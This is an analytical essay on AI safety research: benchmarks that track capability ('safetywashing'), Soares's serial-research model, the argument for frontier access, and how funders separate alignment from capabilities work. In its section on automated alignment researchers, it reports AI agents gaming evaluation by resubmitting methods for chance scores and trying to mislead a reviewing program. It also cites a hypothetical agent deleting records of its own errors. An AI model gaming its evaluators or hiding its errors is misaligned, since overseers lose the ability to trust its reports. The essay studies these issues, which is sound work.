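A benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on which models are tested. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper, pointed out that more capable models usually come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. Capability and safety could then rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive, even with the same questions. The commenter added that a benchmark's designers could lower its correlation by choosing models that had already had safety training.

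One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't show a causal connection and may not persist in more capable models, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

The paper's figures suggest that training can change the relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance. Among models that had only been pretrained, resistance to the three kinds of jailbreak correlated with capability at between −61.5% and −79.2%. After chat training, the correlations weakened to between −28% and −43%. One possible reason is that a weak pretrained model can't write the harmful text an attacker wants, whereas a chat model's resistance also depends on its training to refuse.

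The sample of 26 models is also small, so a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0 to 0.7. The cut-off for a "low" correlation therefore can't distinguish a benchmark unrelated to capability from one that tracks it about as well as the capability tests track one another. The high correlations are more precise, with an interval for MT-Bench of about 0.6 to 0.9. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the models are independent, and eight of them belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

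### Why not compare methods on one model?

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by measuring a single model before and after applying a safety method to it. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work. The Brier score, for example, may isolate calibration well enough when people use it to compare techniques on the same model.

Ren and colleagues object that the convention won't last. Early work on whether image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for a classifier's general accuracy, but later work drifted towards measures that didn't. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers will want to raise it in the easiest way, which may be to use a larger model. They therefore prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as calibration error does.

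This is a good argument about what companies will advertise. It matters less to a reviewer judging one paper, who can check whether the experiments kept the starting model fixed. The reviewer would also want general ability scores from before and after training, since training can still make that model more capable.

### Causes and remedies

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability work passes as safety work. People tend to accept a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even when it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper under other authors' names. Companies want to appear responsible, particularly when regulators or the public are watching. Researchers also describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers. These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often any of them applies.

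The paper documents one misleading use of a benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias with two kinds of question. Ambiguous questions don't say who did something, and a biased model guesses from a stereotype. Clear questions include the answer in the text, so the model mostly has to read carefully. BBQ's designers included the clear questions as a contrast, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

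The paper recommends reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and designing benchmarks to keep that correlation low. Developers should claim improved safety only if safety has improved more than a general gain in capability would explain. The companion post limits this advice to benchmarks that researchers try to score well on. It exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

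The post also advises safety researchers to leave alone problems that larger models will solve anyway and focus on those that will remain. Yet it also expresses the hope that they will find training techniques that tie more safety properties to capability, so that models become safer as they improve. If they succeed, some benchmarks that now correlate weakly with capability will correlate strongly with it. A high correlation may therefore be the result of good safety research in the past. It is a reason for the next researcher to work on a different problem, provided that the benchmark captures the danger people care about and the trend continues.

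### Tests on newer models

The 2024 paper mostly left out closed models such as GPT-4o, and the strongest models it included are now far behind the best. Researchers have since tested parts of its argument on newer models, usually with different benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike, and whether those that claim to measure different things rank them differently. Capability benchmarks with different labels often ranked models alike. Those labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as well as with one another, which supports Ren and colleagues' use of a single capability score. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label. For example, model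 rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

They also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. Some of the agreement in the 2024 figures may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice questions. Eight of the twelve capability tests were multiple choice, as was the version of TruthfulQA with the 81.2% correlation. Format can't explain all of the agreement, since MT-Bench uses open conversation.

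*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the original data to compare the safety benchmarks that had seemed least dependent on capability. Many were almost uncorrelated with one another. The exceptions were the three sets of jailbreaks, which correlated so strongly that the researchers averaged them. The 2024 jailbreak results therefore count as about one finding, and no general "safety" factor seems to explain the rest.

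*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a retest of behaviour. It studied models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability by two exams, MMLU and GPQA. Among 21 models, more capable ones did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), much as in the older MACHIAVELLI result. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation with capability was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.60). The researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of either change.

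Their most useful result may be a mistake they caught, an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety that disappeared when they included more models. The correlation between two of their safety benchmarks was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a steep rise in dangerous capability, with models completing 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% by the time of the report. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that scores on the WMDP benchmark's chemistry questions rose only slightly over a year and varied little between models. If leading models now know much the same chemistry, that test can't rank them by safety. The models still differed greatly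 in how often they refused to help, with 30% of them refusing more than four-fifths of harmful chemistry requests and 25% refusing fewer than two-fifths.

| Result from 2024 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear BBQ questions track capability (76.8%) | Desai and colleagues find that BBQ accuracy goes with reasoning | Yes, in substance |
| More capable models resist jailbreaks slightly less (−28% to −43%) | +0.08, then +0.34, in Wang and colleagues' tests | The link is still weak, but the negative sign has gone |
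| More capable models behave worse in MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%) | −0.44, then −0.16, on a different test of misbehaviour | Doubtful |
| More capable models know more that is useful for weapons (−81% to −88%) | Hacking ability has risen steeply; leading models barely differ on WMDP's chemistry questions | Probably over time, less clearly between current models |
| More capable models are more sycophantic (−66.8%) | No new figure in these studies | Unknown |
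| MT-Bench, ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability (79% to 82%) | No direct retest in these studies | Likely for similar tests, but unconfirmed |

TruthfulQA had once seemed less dependent on scale but became more dependent on it as models improved, and the companion post called it reasonable to predict the same change in the sycophancy result.

### Looking safe through weakness

Safetywashing makes a capable model look safe, but some benchmarks instead make weak models look safer than they are. AgentHarm gives a model tools and harmful tasks, then measures how much of each task it completes. A model that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. We can't tell from the AgentHarm score alone how much of the model's safety came from refusing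 and how much from failing.

R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, has a different weakness. Its headline measure, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of

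F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the measure used. F1 correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16.

The same trick works on refusal tests, since a model that refuses every request gives no harmful help. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that researchers usually equate safety with refusing harmful questions, though some now also count whether the refusal is helpful, for instance by explaining the reason. To compare models fairly, researchers also need to know how each model handles harmless requests and whether it could have carried out the harmful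 ones.

### Equally capable, unequally safe

Models of similar ability often get different safety scores, which suggests that the scores reflect more than capability. After adjusting for models' exam results, Wang and colleagues found substantial differences between developers in both blackmail and jailbreak tests. The exams may have missed other relevant abilities, and most developers had only a few models included, so the study can't show that company training policies caused the differences.

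*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities. It measured general capability by scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those scores and safety. Ren and colleagues had listed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark, then found that it correlated with capability at 62.1%, so using it to measure capability is consistent with their findings.

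Comparisons between individual models also suggest that safety benchmarks measure something besides capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in its capability rankings but ninth on an index of six tests for risky behaviour, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came a close second in capability and first in safety. The index includes MACHIAVELLI, a calibration test and a jailbreak test, three types of measure that had looked fairly independent of capability in 2024. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 of the company's V3.2 without reasoning. One pair of models can't establish whether reasoning makes models less safe, but factors besides capability, including how each developer trains its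 models to refuse, could explain much of the wide range in scores.

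## When is research that advances both worth doing?

If a project improves both safety and capabilities, a funder has to weigh one against the other, whatever label the project gets. The usual starting point is Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. For example, a vaccine does more good before a pandemic than after it.

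The idea suggests that AI research is worth doing if it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI has occasionally heard people argue that two units of alignment progress justify one unit of capabilities progress. He thinks most projects people defend this way do more harm than good.

### Soares's objection

Soares imagines that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could work on in parallel. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before. Four researchers could work on the strands at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't finish any strand in less than 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years, because it leaves only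 24 years for the strands.

In this model, researchers finish in time only if

T ≥ S and N·T + A ≥ 900

where T is the number of years until powerful AI, S is the length of the longest serial strand, N is the number of people doing parallel work, and A is any extra parallel work from a new project.

Suppose powerful AI is 25 years away and 40 people do parallel work. They complete 1,000 person-years, the four serial strands finish just in time, and the field succeeds. If a project then contributes another 300 person-years of parallel work but brings powerful AI one year closer, the field completes 1,260 person-years of parallel work, far more than it needs, but each serial strand stops a year short. The project looks excellent under the simple rule because it raises total alignment research from 1,100 to 1,356 person-years, but it causes the field to fail because the serial work is unfinished.

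Soares thinks many people can work in parallel on observing how current models behave, but theoretical work mostly has to be done in sequence. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields built on subtly bad concepts until a new generation knew enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, a rush of talented people in the final five years won't be enough.

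He is more favourable to theoretical work such as agent foundations, even when it might advance capabilities, because it makes serial progress and he expects its researchers to keep dangerous advances to themselves. He admits that unusual research of this kind could bring powerful AI much closer, if it brings it closer at all.

### When the verdict reverses

The same project can be fatal, decisive or useless, depending on the other numbers.

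| Assumptions | Years until powerful AI | Longest serial strand | Parallel person-years | Without the project | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's serial work, 40 parallel researchers | 25, or 24 with the project | 25 years | 1,000, or 1,260 | Success | Failure |
| More time, 25 parallel researchers | 30, or 29 | 25 years | 750, or 1,025 | Failure | Success |
| Less serial work, 25 parallel researchers | 25, or 24 | 15 years | 625, or 900 | Failure | Success |
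| Little time, 25 parallel researchers | 10, or 9 | 25 years | 250, or 525 | Failure | Failure |

In the last row, where there is already too little time, losing a year appears harmless only because the length of the serial work is treated as known. Suppose the longest strand is equally likely to take any time up to 40 years. With 20 years left, the chance of finishing it is 50%, and losing a year lowers this to 47.5%. If the parallel work had a 60% chance of success, the project would need to raise that to just over 63% to make up for the lost year. With only three years left, losing one cuts the chance of finishing the serial work from 7.5% to 5%, and the project would have to raise the parallel work's chance from 60% to 90%, so losing a year matters more when few remain.

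The verdict can also reverse if some research is possible only on advanced models. Suppose one strand of research takes five years and can't start until a certain kind of model exists. If that model is six years away and dangerous AI is ten, researchers have only four years for the work. A project that brings the model two years closer and dangerous AI one year closer gives them the five they need. Bringing both one year closer would still leave four years, and bringing only dangerous AI closer would leave less. Christiano's argument about stored-up progress relies on a similar effect.

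Critics of Soares doubt that much serial work can proceed without capabilities research. A theorist who can't test ideas on a working system may spend 25 years on a mistake. Serial work may still take a long time, though, because experiments can also depend on one another. Nobody has measured the proportions, and Soares offers his numbers only as a toy model. But his example refutes the simple rule as a general principle, because it shows that a project can add much more to safety research than it takes away and still do harm.

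### The case for frontier models

Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers also need to learn how a safety method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will provide compelling evidence of the danger.

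Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It said that it wanted to "differentially accelerate" safety work, and sorted its own research into three types:

- "capabilities", which makes models better at tasks in general, and which it mostly doesn't publish
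- "alignment capabilities", which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF
- "alignment science", which tests whether models are really aligned and whether the training methods will keep working

Anthropic said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it to the public only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This example shows that a company can study a frontier model without selling it, and so without immediately giving competitors a reason to hurry.

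But the argument can justify too much. *The Checklist*, a plan by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, says the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology, which it could lose if it ran short of computing power or a training run failed. By that reasoning, almost any capabilities research at a company with a safety team helps safety, because it keeps the company at the frontier. A funder would still need to ask which experiments require the new model rather than a slightly older one.

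Anthropic's position has since changed. In September 2026, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and arguing that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He had not supported a pause in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thinks the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that he compared studying alignment on those earlier models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

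These two positions are consistent. If the informative models didn't exist in 2023, waiting then would have given researchers little useful time, whereas each extra year now gives them more time with those models. This reasoning applies only to research that needs such models. Theorists could have used a pause in 2023, and in Soares's view their work was scarcer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI. He still rejects stopping development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI accelerates safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as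 possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

People also disagree about how close to the frontier a safety-minded company has to be. Anthropic hopes to set an example that its competitors will copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that racing to build superintelligence leads others to race too, and that a company could set the same example from second place. The objection also applies to research, since most experiments on advanced models don't require the most advanced one.

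### Less time with each generation

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier research may help safety, since more capable systems may be better subjects to study and may do some of the research themselves. But if AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less safety progress at each level of capability.

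A hypothetical example shows why both sides can claim that the evidence favours them. Suppose models pass through three levels of capability and normally spend two years at each. Better models make researchers more productive, so the field produces 100 units of safety research a year at the first level, 200 at the second and 400 at the third.

| Pace | After three years | By the end of the third level |
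|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 units | 1,400 units |
| Twice as fast | 700 units | 700 units |

If the danger comes from what systems can do, it is better to count safety progress by capability level than by date. The faster pace produces more research in three years, but by then the faster developers are ready to build a fourth and more dangerous level, with half the research that slower developers would have when ready to build it. Speeding up can still help if it affects the levels unevenly, for instance if developers move quickly past models that researchers learn little from and leave more time for those they learn a lot from.

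Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They borrow a model from Carlsmith, in which an AI developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system would fall outside that range, but this doesn't help if competition prevents the developer from holding it back. Someone who justifies capabilities research by the safety tests it makes possible should therefore explain who could act on a bad result.

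Alignment is also only one of the problems that take time, and legislation and international agreements can't speed up in proportion to AI. *Against racing to AGI* is about states and companies that race, so its argument applies only weakly to one researcher, whose project might bring powerful AI a few hours closer. The researcher should still weigh that small harm against the project's benefit, even if the benefit is also small.

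### Methods that developers want to use

Soares's model and the count of research by level both leave out whether anyone will use the results. Researchers might finish a solution in time, only for developers to ignore it because it makes their products worse. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the software company AE Studio, argues that alignment researchers should look for methods that also improve performance, because companies are building ever more capable AI anyway and will adopt such methods even if they don't care about safety. The best imaginable method would eliminate existential risk and improve capabilities so much that no serious competitor could do without it.

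The essay's main example is RLHF, which all the leading laboratories have adopted to some degree. It also proposes building concern for other people into an AI's goals, in the hope that this would make the system both safer and better at cooperation. In an earlier AE Studio survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability of also advancing capabilities", and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities goals are mutually exclusive. These are weak tests of opinion, because "some probability" could be tiny and even a very cautious researcher might reject both statements.

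Whether an alignment tax is negative depends on what the training is compared with. Suppose a model scores 70 on ordinary work, and training it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests raises the score to 80. If the same training without the refusals would raise it to 82, the whole package has a negative tax of 10 points, but the refusals lower the score by 2. A company that cares only about performance would adopt the training and drop the refusals. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* suspects that RLHF works like this. AE Studio's reply distinguishes methods that people can use for either safety or performance from methods whose safety and performance benefits are inseparable. Only the second kind guarantees that a company seeking performance also gets the safety.

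Another commenter notes that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe transformative AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. RLHF may be an example. According to the essay, RLHF "probably won't scale", so its success shows that developers adopt useful methods, but not that they will have one for the most dangerous systems. AE Studio also warns against pressing ahead with capabilities before robust methods of this kind exist.

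The adoption argument is strongest for a method that addresses a serious failure and that developers would otherwise reject as too expensive. It is weak for a method that mostly improves performance, because developers will find such methods themselves.

### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, the supply of researchers would no longer be fixed in these calculations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt from April, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. The copies of Claude closed 97% after five further days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost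 of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from this one puzzle to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. They then shared their results and tried again. The rules forbade using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of Claude or any larger model.

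The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.5 to 0.8 would have closed 60% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A model that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of about 57%, but a geometric mean of 40%.

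The automated researchers mitigated all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not seen. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

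For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

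A further experiment came closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is better than that of the April attempt at production scale, but Sonnet 5 worked directly towards the conversational tests used for scoring, which covered only the ten chosen failures. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

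A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation.

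### Does automation help capabilities just as much?

Nothing in the August procedure is specific to alignment. If a developer replaced the safety benchmarks with mathematics problems, the same agents could search for ways to make a model better at mathematics. The study didn't test this. It rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on three tests of general ability but had no rule against methods that raised them, so we can't tell from it how much the discovered methods might advance capabilities.

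Automated researchers may help capabilities research more than alignment research. They do best when a program can score their work quickly, and capabilities researchers have many such scores. Anthropic observed in April that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because the harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments slow.

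*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome than slow progress. Even without sabotaging anything, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then trust a system they had failed to align. A comparable error in capabilities research is usually easier to find, because the new model performs worse than its designers expected.

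On the other hand, a 30-minute experiment on one chip costs very little, while improvements to the largest models may need expensive training runs to confirm. Automated researchers might therefore accelerate this kind of alignment work more than they accelerate frontier training. A company can also assign more of them to alignment, although competition gives it a reason to assign them to capabilities. The worry is already real, since AI's growing role in building its successors is one of the two developments that led Amodei to call for a slowdown, The Indian Express reports.

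Automation also changes the trade that Soares objected to. An automated researcher in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments. At 2,000 hours a year, 900 person-years would cost about $7 million. Claude can't yet replace a human researcher hour for hour, but the price suggests that parallel work on measurable problems could soon be plentiful. There is much less evidence that automated researchers can shorten serial work. In August they mostly refined methods that were already prominent in the literature, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same basic technique. When the human researchers required more novel ideas, those ideas did much better in simulated conversations about power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. A project that gives up a year for more parallel research is therefore harder to justify than when Soares described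 the trade, unless automated researchers also learn to develop new concepts quickly.

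## How does the boundary affect who gets money and computing power?

Funders have to accept some applications and reject others, so they have to draw a line between alignment and capabilities research. Most draw it by listing the topics or failures they care about, and few ask how far a project might also advance capabilities. A company that promises a fixed share of its budget to safety has a harder job, because the size of that share depends on which work it counts as safety.

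### Failures that better models will fix

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Grants could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation. Applications closed in April 2025.

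A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives the conditions for 21 research areas. In the area covering jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, applicants must look for inputs that lead a model to competently pursue an undesirable goal. Inputs that only cause it to hallucinate, misunderstand or make mistakes while pursuing a harmless goal don't qualify. Open Philanthropy expects "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make their models more capable.

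Open Philanthropy admits that there is no sharp boundary. It suggests checking whether the model's actions serve some goal at several points in time or in different situations. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files because it mistyped a command would fall outside this area, but one that deleted whichever files recorded its own errors, and still found them after researchers had moved and renamed them, would fall inside it.

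This condition separates failures where the model was unable from those where it was misdirected. The rationale is that work on inability is less neglected, because developers will fix it anyway. That prediction can be wrong in particular cases. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics but hallucinated more, so greater ability doesn't remove every incompetent failure as predicted.

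Research on false statements can still qualify elsewhere in the call. Open Philanthropy is especially interested in probes that can detect when a model is about to output a falsehood. Probes are small programs that read a model's internal activity while it runs. By contrast, a project that taught a model more facts, so that it made fewer errors, would be hard to fit into any of the 21 areas. Both projects might reduce the falsehoods that reach users, but the probe works only if the model somehow represents the statement as false, which makes it useful against deception as well as error.

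Open Philanthropy applies similar distinctions in other areas:

- Research on how models behave must examine what they choose to do when several courses of action are open. Studies of how they learn skills or understand language don't qualify.
- Research on how models exploit human ratings must involve raters who make real mistakes. Showing that a model can fool a learned reward model isn't enough.
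- Research on getting models to reason in plain language must go further than companies already have an incentive to go.

The condition on ratings is close to Christiano's view of RLHF. A study of how a model learns to fool its raters can get a grant, but the guide doesn't mention routine work to make a chatbot more pleasing. However, Open Philanthropy left some room for projects outside its 21 areas.

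### Spillover seldom counts against an application

Across all 21 areas, Open Philanthropy neither asks applicants to estimate how much their work might advance capabilities nor rejects projects that might advance them a lot. It sometimes treats better performance as an advantage. In one of its favourite areas, for example, it wants researchers to use their understanding of a model's internals to draw out the model's full abilities during safety tests. It suggests that a strong version of this could make the model more capable in a way that people can understand, perhaps by finding and removing "noise" in its parameters.

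It also prefers new approaches to superintelligence that could compete with current language models in computing efficiency, although it will consider less efficient ones. Developers are more likely to adopt an efficient method, but an efficient new way of training AI could also greatly advance capabilities.

Open Philanthropy's call includes theoretical work on why neural networks generalise so well. It concedes that some of the questions aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI, but hopes the answers will help predict how models behave in new situations. Someone might later use this work to improve capabilities, much as H3's designers used interpretability research. A funder that applied Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire would at least ask about that possibility.

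Open Philanthropy also pays for some research that it doesn't present as alignment. In a separate 2025 call for tests of AI capabilities, it offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant. In its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving sought AI that would help people reason and make better decisions. The request closed in February 2026, and Coefficient Giving expected to fund fewer projects than first announced because it was winding down its forecasting fund. Making AI more useful for reasoning looks like capabilities research, but a funder may still want it if it helps society handle other risks.

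### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of public, philanthropic and corporate funders. The fund began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards to more than 60 projects, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging about £450,000. The government had expected a second round, but AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

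UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the Alignment Project's scope with two questions: how to design AI systems that don't attempt actions that endanger collective security, and how to prevent systems from carrying out such actions even when they may attempt them. Christiano's definition of alignment covers only the first. The Alignment Project funds research on both, so its reviewers don't have to choose between intent alignment and outcome alignment.

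UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that reviewers judge initial applications by their relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, but it lists no criterion for capability spillover. Under the guidance, applicants should consider the needs of industry or regulators, and some may receive venture capital to develop commercial alignment products. A method that also makes models more useful may therefore have an advantage. Each funder in the coalition, which now includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, can also score full applications by its own criteria, so the published criteria may not be the only ones used.

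The Alignment Project also offers computing power for experiments that academics usually can't afford, so a university researcher may be able to run an experiment only if it falls within the project's scope. In its guide, Open Philanthropy asks applicants proposing expensive work on new model designs or on reasoning in plain language to be clear about their budget. For example, they might say how much computing power they might need to find out whether an idea works, and how much to test whether it can compete with existing methods. A funder worried about spillover could then pay for the first experiment and decide about the second later.

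The US National Science Foundation drew the line more explicitly in 2023, in a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The programme excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy. This rule resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach, but it concerns the source of the safety gain. A safety method that also improves accuracy can still qualify, as long as the better accuracy isn't the main reason the system is safer.

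Schmidt Sciences, another member of the British coalition, defines its scope by risk rather than alignment. Its 2026 call sought research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems, according to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The call offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for projects lasting one to three years.

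| Programme | What qualifies | Does capability spillover count against a project? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas, with separate conditions for each | No rule against it; the jailbreak area excludes failures of competence | About $40 million |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Preventing dangerous actions, or designing AI that doesn't attempt them | No published criterion | Over £27 million |
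| National Science Foundation, 2023 | Research on safe learning systems | Not by itself, but safety must not be mainly a by-product of better performance | $20 million |

These rules could lead to different decisions about process supervision, which rewards correct steps of reasoning. The National Science Foundation's reviewers would have had to decide whether the method's safety benefit came mainly from better mathematical accuracy or from reasoning that people can follow. The Alignment Project's reviewers would ask whether it helps to prevent dangerous actions, and could ignore the gain in mathematics. Open Philanthropy would look for work that companies weren't already doing, or for a test of whether the method still works when a model tries to deceive its overseers.

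### Leaving it to the grantmakers

Small grants have depended more on who decides than on written rules. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. It relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their working lives on research, policy or running organisations. One of the fund's managers said that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of a field, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. The managers decided in 2026 to close the fund.

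EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with a Transformative AI Fund, which focuses on technical safety and governance. The new fund starts with about $1 million, and its grants are typically below $150,000. It will also consider some other work, such as research on whether AI systems can be conscious. The announcement includes no rule on capability spillover, so applicants can't tell from it whether EA Funds would object to a project that advances both safety and capabilities.

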